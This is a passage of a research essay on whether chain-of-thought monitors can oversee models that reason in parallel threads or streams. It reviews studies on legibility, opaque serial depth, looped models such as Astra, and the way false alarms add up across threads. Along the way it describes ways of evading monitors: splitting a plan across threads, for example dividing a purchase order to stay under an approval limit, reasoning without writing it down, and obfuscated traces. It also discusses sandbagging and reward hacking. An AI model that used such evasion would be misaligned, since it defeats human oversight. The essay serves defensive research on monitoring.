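Emmons and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the legibility and coverage of models' chains of thought from 0 to 4. They used only hard questions that the models had answered correctly, because a model may not need its chain on an easy question, and a muddled chain behind a wrong answer may reflect only a lack of ability. Five models from 2025 scored 97.3 to 99.9 percent for legibility and 95.3 to 99.4 percent for coverage. To check the ratings, the researchers deliberately damaged good chains. Encoding or garbling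 the text brought legibility down to 50 percent or less, and deleting steps lowered coverage. The high scores show that these models reason readably by default but, as Emmons and colleagues point out, not what happens when a model tries to evade a monitor.

Readable text can also fail to support a correct answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models with 124 million weights on artificial school math problems. A program could check whether each step used the right quantities. On problems like those in training, which needed up to 15 operations, correct answers nearly always came with valid reasoning. On the hardest problems, which needed 23 operations, 58.0 percent of the answers were correct, and 31.6 percent of those had invalid reasoning.

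Over half of the invalid chains passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity. In one problem, a manatee's organs are its salivary glands plus its ilea (parts of the intestine). There are 21 salivary glands per manatee and 21 manatees per salt marsh. A step that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands gets the right number from the wrong source, and a monitor that only checks the arithmetic would accept it. With parallel threads, the same kind of mistake could be taking a correct number from the wrong thread.

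Puduppully and colleagues keep their conclusion narrow, since invalid text doesn't prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally, and they didn't measure faithfulness. Large models may also behave differently from small ones trained on a single kind of problem. Still, the reasoning became less reliable as problems differed more from the training examples, even though training didn't reward hiding anything. Larger models also sometimes leave out considerations that affected their answers.

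How much a monitor catches also depends on the behavior it is looking for. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores monitors by multiplying the share of bad cases they catch by the share of harmless cases they clear, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. The paper's own monitor, a model with 4 billion weights, averaged 69.6 out of 100 over 11 categories when told exactly what to look for. Catching 83 percent of bad cases and clearing 84 percent of harmless ones would give about that score. The monitor scored 96.8 for sandbagging (doing badly on a test on purpose) but 18.0 for reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored). The best of the nine monitors in the comparison scored 43.9 for reward hacking.

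An imperfect monitor can still be valuable. Yan and colleagues cite OpenAI's analysis of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, in which the company concluded that a chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

### The one direct test of parallel streams

Su and colleagues tested their 27-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one, both trained on the same 3,864 synthetic conversations. Eight of the ten streams are for private thinking, with roles such as skepticism, curiosity and free association. GPT-5.4-mini judged the reasoning of each trained model and of the model it started from. The table gives shares of test items, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

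| Measure | 8B, original | 8B, streams | 27B, original | 27B, streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions that someone may be monitoring | 0.37 (0.24–0.51) | 0.84 (0.74–0.94) | 0.90 (0.79–0.98) | 0.96 (0.90–1.00) |
| Reasoning mentions it, answer doesn't | 0.37 (0.24–0.51) | 0.58 (0.44–0.72) | 0.78 (0.67–0.89) | 0.74 (0.62–0.84) |
| Monitor picks the right label for a hidden behavior | 0.30 (0.18–0.42) | 0.43 (0.22–0.65) | 0.26 (0.14–0.38) | 0.44 (0.30–0.58) |
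| Reasoning raises a relevant concern, answer doesn't | 0.07 (0.00–0.14) | 0.42 (0.30–0.56) | 0.06 (0.00–0.14) | 0.44 (0.30–0.58) |

Su and colleagues write that the stream models are substantially more monitorable on all four measures, but at 27 billion weights the score on the second fell from 0.78 to 0.74. This isn't necessarily bad, because a model loses points on this measure when it tells the user that it may be under observation. The stream model did so in 22 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent for the original.

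The last measure has the same ambiguity, and it matters more there. The test used 50 everyday situations, such as a question about extreme dieting, where one relevant concern is the risk to the heart. A model scores a point only if this risk appears in its reasoning but not in its answer to the user. The rise from 0.06 to 0.44 is far too large to be chance, but part of it could come from answers that leave more out rather than reasoning that raises more concerns, and the published figures don't separate the two.

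At 27 billion weights, the monitor labelled 22 of 50 items correctly, up from 13. The improvement is likely but not certain, because the intervals overlap, and treating the two sets of results as independent gives a difference of 0.18 with an interval from about zero to 0.36. Su and colleagues compare the monitor's accuracy with the 0.17 expected from guessing randomly among the six labels. But accuracy on these items means little, because 23 of the 50 had the same label, "deceptive compliance". A monitor that always chose that label would be useless, yet it would have scored 0.46, slightly more than the stream model's 0.44.

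Su and colleagues compared the stream models only with the original models, which hadn't had this training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the training data. Claude Opus models wrote the training conversations and included a skeptic and several other commentators in each one. A model trained on the same commentary in one long chain might have raised just as many concerns. Su and colleagues did train a single-stream model on the same material as the stream models in their speed and security tests, but not in this comparison.

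The software also gave the judge each stream as a separate block labeled with its role, so the judge never had to work out which token came first, which is the hard part of reading concurrent text. The results are encouraging for streams that comment on a conversation, but they provide little evidence about whether a monitor can follow threads that build on one another.

### How much a model can work out without writing it down

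A monitor that reads text can only catch reasoning that the model writes down. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) ask how long a calculation can get before some of it has to appear as text. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest sequence of operations between one readable output and the next in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Operations that can run side by side don't add to it. Adding up eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because four additions can run at once, then two, then one.

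In an ordinary transformer, information moves up through the layers and can return to the bottom only as a written token. A calculation with more dependent steps than one pass allows must therefore go through the text. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper limit that depends on T, the number of tokens in the text:

$$\text{depth}\le 11{,}322+20\log_2 T$$

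With 16,384 tokens, the limit is 11,602 steps. If four threads of this length share a cache, each token can attend to 65,536 others. T doubles twice, which adds only 40 steps to the limit. The threads exchange keys and values that nobody can read, but what one thread computes in a given layer can affect another thread only in that layer and those above it, so the exchange doesn't let the calculation start again from the bottom layer.

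Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, work out how other designs compare. Agents that exchange text add no depth, while running the layers several times before each token multiplies it. So does latent reasoning, in which the model feeds its internal state back into itself instead of writing a token. Applying those rules to the Gemma figure gives:

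| Design | Approximate limit on unwritten serial steps |
|---|---|
| Sixteen isolated threads of 1,024 tokens | 11,520 |
| One chain of 16,384 tokens | 11,600 |
| Four threads of 16,384 tokens over a shared cache | 11,640 |
| One chain, with all layers run twice for each token | 23,200 |
| 1,000 steps of latent reasoning | 11.6 million |

Running layers repeatedly is called recurrent depth, and a model that does it is a looped transformer. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had used the method in part of its Astra model, which alarmed some safety researchers. Astra's model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

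It isn't clear whether a new technique made Astra's thoughts less transparent. OpenAI disputes reporting that it may have, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka says looping doesn't by itself suppress visible reasoning, since ordinary layers also compute things before the next token. Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear, though they think greater depth may have contributed. OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of Astra hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

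The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* argues that Pachocki's statement is reassuring about Astra but less so about later models, because a developer might be able to raise the number of loops easily. It also quotes the researcher Geoffrey Irving, who has been asking experts on circuit complexity about limits on depth. So far they think such a limit is of much use only if it is very low. If so, the 11,600 steps available to an ordinary chain may already be enough for some unwritten planning, and threads would have the same problem.

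Loops let a model do more between two tokens, where a monitor has no text to read, while threads let it write more tokens side by side, all of them readable in principle. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that a model that writes a lot of text at once may learn to write in ways that are harder to follow. They suggest that a sentence per pass seems fine and 10,000 tokens concerning. By that standard, four threads or ten streams are well within the acceptable range.

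### What threads take away and what they add

The clearest danger is a plan split between threads. For example, one purchasing thread might look up the approval limit while the other divides the order to stay under it. Long single chains can cause similar trouble, since Yan and colleagues have to cut them into overlapping windows to fit their monitor. But a single chain has one order, and a program can cut it anywhere. With two threads, related steps can appear thousands of tokens apart in the log, in whatever order it prints them.

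Parallel threads also produce more text in the same time. To keep up with four Hogwild! threads, a live monitor would have to read about 3.5 times as fast as for one. A single chain of the same total length would contain just as much text but take longer to appear. Axios reports one researcher's view that AI agents already produce too much activity for people to monitor without more AI.

A monitor can also be too late if the model answers while it is still thinking, as in AsyncReasoning. Holding back the response until the monitor has read the matching thoughts would fix this, but would lose some of the speed the method was designed to provide.

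When many threads end in one synthesis, a busy reader is likely to read only the synthesis and miss whatever it leaves out. Linking each claim to its source in the threads would make the threads easier to check.

A thread with one small task may, however, be easier to follow than a chain that moves between several. Emmons and colleagues' scorer marked chains down for legibility as "repetitive and circular" or "very convoluted". Isolated threads with separate subtasks could avoid some of these problems. The benefit is doubtful when every thread attempts the whole problem, because each thread is then as long as an ordinary chain. It is also doubtful for shared-cache threads, which can be hard to follow without reading the others.

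Under the depth formula, shorter threads leave only slightly less room for unwritten reasoning. Cutting the text from 16,384 tokens to 1,024 lowers the depth limit by 80 steps, or 0.7 percent. But threads can add readable work without adding depth, which makes them a safer way to use more computation than loops or latent reasoning.

Reserving a stream for the model's concerns is the most promising idea. Su and colleagues argue that such a stream doesn't have to help solve the problem, so the model can use it to note that a request seems risky or that it may be taking a test. They expect the model to face less pressure to hide things if training doesn't work against the stream, which may be optimistic. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes how training a model only on its outputs can still make its reasoning look safer than it is, because the model may generalize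 from writing safe-looking answers to writing safe-looking thoughts. All the streams come from the same weights, so rewarding harmless-looking answers could change the concern stream too. A stream meant to be skeptical may also produce doubts about harmless requests, and a monitor would have to learn to ignore most of these doubts.

### False alarms add up

Suppose a monitor reads each thread separately and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless threads. If a run has 16 threads and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

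$$1-0.99^{16}\approx 0.149$$

In 10,000 harmless runs, that makes about 1,490 false alarms, compared with 100 for a single chain with the same error rate. With 64 threads, nearly half of harmless runs would trigger an alarm.

Real threads share a prompt, so their errors won't be fully independent. A question about poisons may set off the monitor in all 16 threads, which still counts as one flagged run. The true rate lies between 1 percent, if the errors always coincide, and 16 percent, if they never do.

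A stricter cutoff reduces false alarms but misses more threads with real evidence. To keep false alarms at 1 percent of runs with 16 independent threads, the monitor can flag only 0.063 percent of harmless threads, or about one in 1,600. Suppose the scores of harmless threads follow a bell curve, and a thread with real evidence scores three standard deviations higher on average. A cutoff that flags 1 percent of harmless threads would then catch 75 percent of the threads with evidence, while the stricter cutoff would catch 41 percent.

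Yan and colleagues combine the scores of different windows by averaging the two highest and comparing the result with a cutoff set beforehand on other data. The same method could combine threads' scores. With an invented cutoff of 0.6, two threads that score 0.7 each would raise an alarm. But if the two highest scores were 0.9 and 0.2, the average would be 0.55 and there would be no alarm, so the rule can miss strong evidence in a single thread. If the two purchasing threads each score 0.1, no way of averaging or picking scores will find the plan, so the monitor has to read the threads together.

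| What the monitor reads | Amount, for 16 threads of 4,000 tokens and a synthesis of 1,000 | What it is good for | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each thread separately | 64,000 tokens in 16 parts | Open statements of bad intent, while the threads are still running | Plans split between threads |
| The merged log | 64,000 tokens in one text, plus the timing | Split plans, and claims that one thread took from another | A short remark in a very long text |
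| Only the synthesis | 1,000 tokens | Harmful content in the final answer | Anything the synthesis leaves out |

An operator could save money by monitoring each thread separately and sending only flagged runs to a second monitor that reads the merged log. But if a harmful plan were split well across threads, no thread would be flagged and the run would never reach the second monitor. The second monitor would therefore also have to read a random sample of unflagged runs and every run that can do serious damage, such as one that can make payments or change access rights.

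### A fair test

The obvious experiment would give one model the same tasks using a single chain, isolated threads, and threads that share a cache. Hogwild! makes this fairly easy because it needs no retraining and its software can hide the threads from one another. The same weights could produce all three kinds of reasoning, which would remove the main doubt about Su and colleagues' result. A format that needs training would require a control model trained on the same text with the threads written one after another.

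The tasks should be hard enough that the model needs to write out its reasoning, and the researchers must know the right verdict without relying on that reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list three kinds of test from OpenAI's work on monitorability, which carry over to threads:

- In an intervention test, the researchers add something to some of the prompts, such as a hint at the answer, and the monitor has to tell which runs had it. With threads, they could give the hint to only one.
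- In a process test, the monitor has to tell which reasoning steps the model used.
- In an outcome test, the monitor has to predict a property of the response, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

Some tasks should include evidence that makes sense only when two threads are combined, because threads will probably do worst on these tasks. Other runs should include instructions for the model to evade the monitor, since a monitor that works on a cooperative model may fail when the model tries to evade it.

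The researchers should give all three arrangements the same total number of tokens and report how many tasks each one solves. Otherwise a method could look safer because it has less text to search or because the model fails at the harmful tasks. They should then test the same monitor on each thread separately, on the merged log, and on the final answer alone. For the single chain, they would test it on the whole chain and on the answer alone.

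Researchers should fix the false-alarm rate at, say, 1 percent of whole runs, with a separate cutoff for each combination of arrangement and monitor. They can set the cutoffs on one set of harmless runs and check them on another. In 2,000 harmless runs, a rate of 1 percent means about 20 false alarms, which puts the estimated rate between roughly 0.6 and 1.5 percent. Distinguishing detection rates of 75 and 65 percent takes about 330 harmful runs in each arrangement, assuming an 80 percent chance of noticing the difference. By comparison, Su and colleagues had 50 items for six labels.

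Two further controls would help explain the result. The first is to scramble the timing in the merged log while keeping each thread's own text in order. With shared-cache threads, a drop in detection would show that the monitor had been using the timing. With isolated threads, the timing carries no information, so a drop would point to a weakness in the monitor. The second is to run a monitor that reads only the prompt. Fatima's *When Depth Adds Nothing* shows why this is needed. It tested whether simple classifiers that read a model's internal state could replace text monitoring, using a tiny looped model that could exploit a leak in its task. The classifiers were perfect, but so were classifiers given only the input, so those reading the internal state may have detected the leak and nothing about the model's reasoning.

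If detection falls equally for isolated and shared-cache threads, the cause is probably the splitting of the text. If it falls only for shared-cache threads, the likely cause is the exchange between them. Developers could run this test on their commercial systems now, but outsiders would need access to the threads and their timing. Redwood Research has proposed that companies give outside experts the full results of their monitorability experiments, and that the experts run their own tests on different architectures and training methods, for example every six months.
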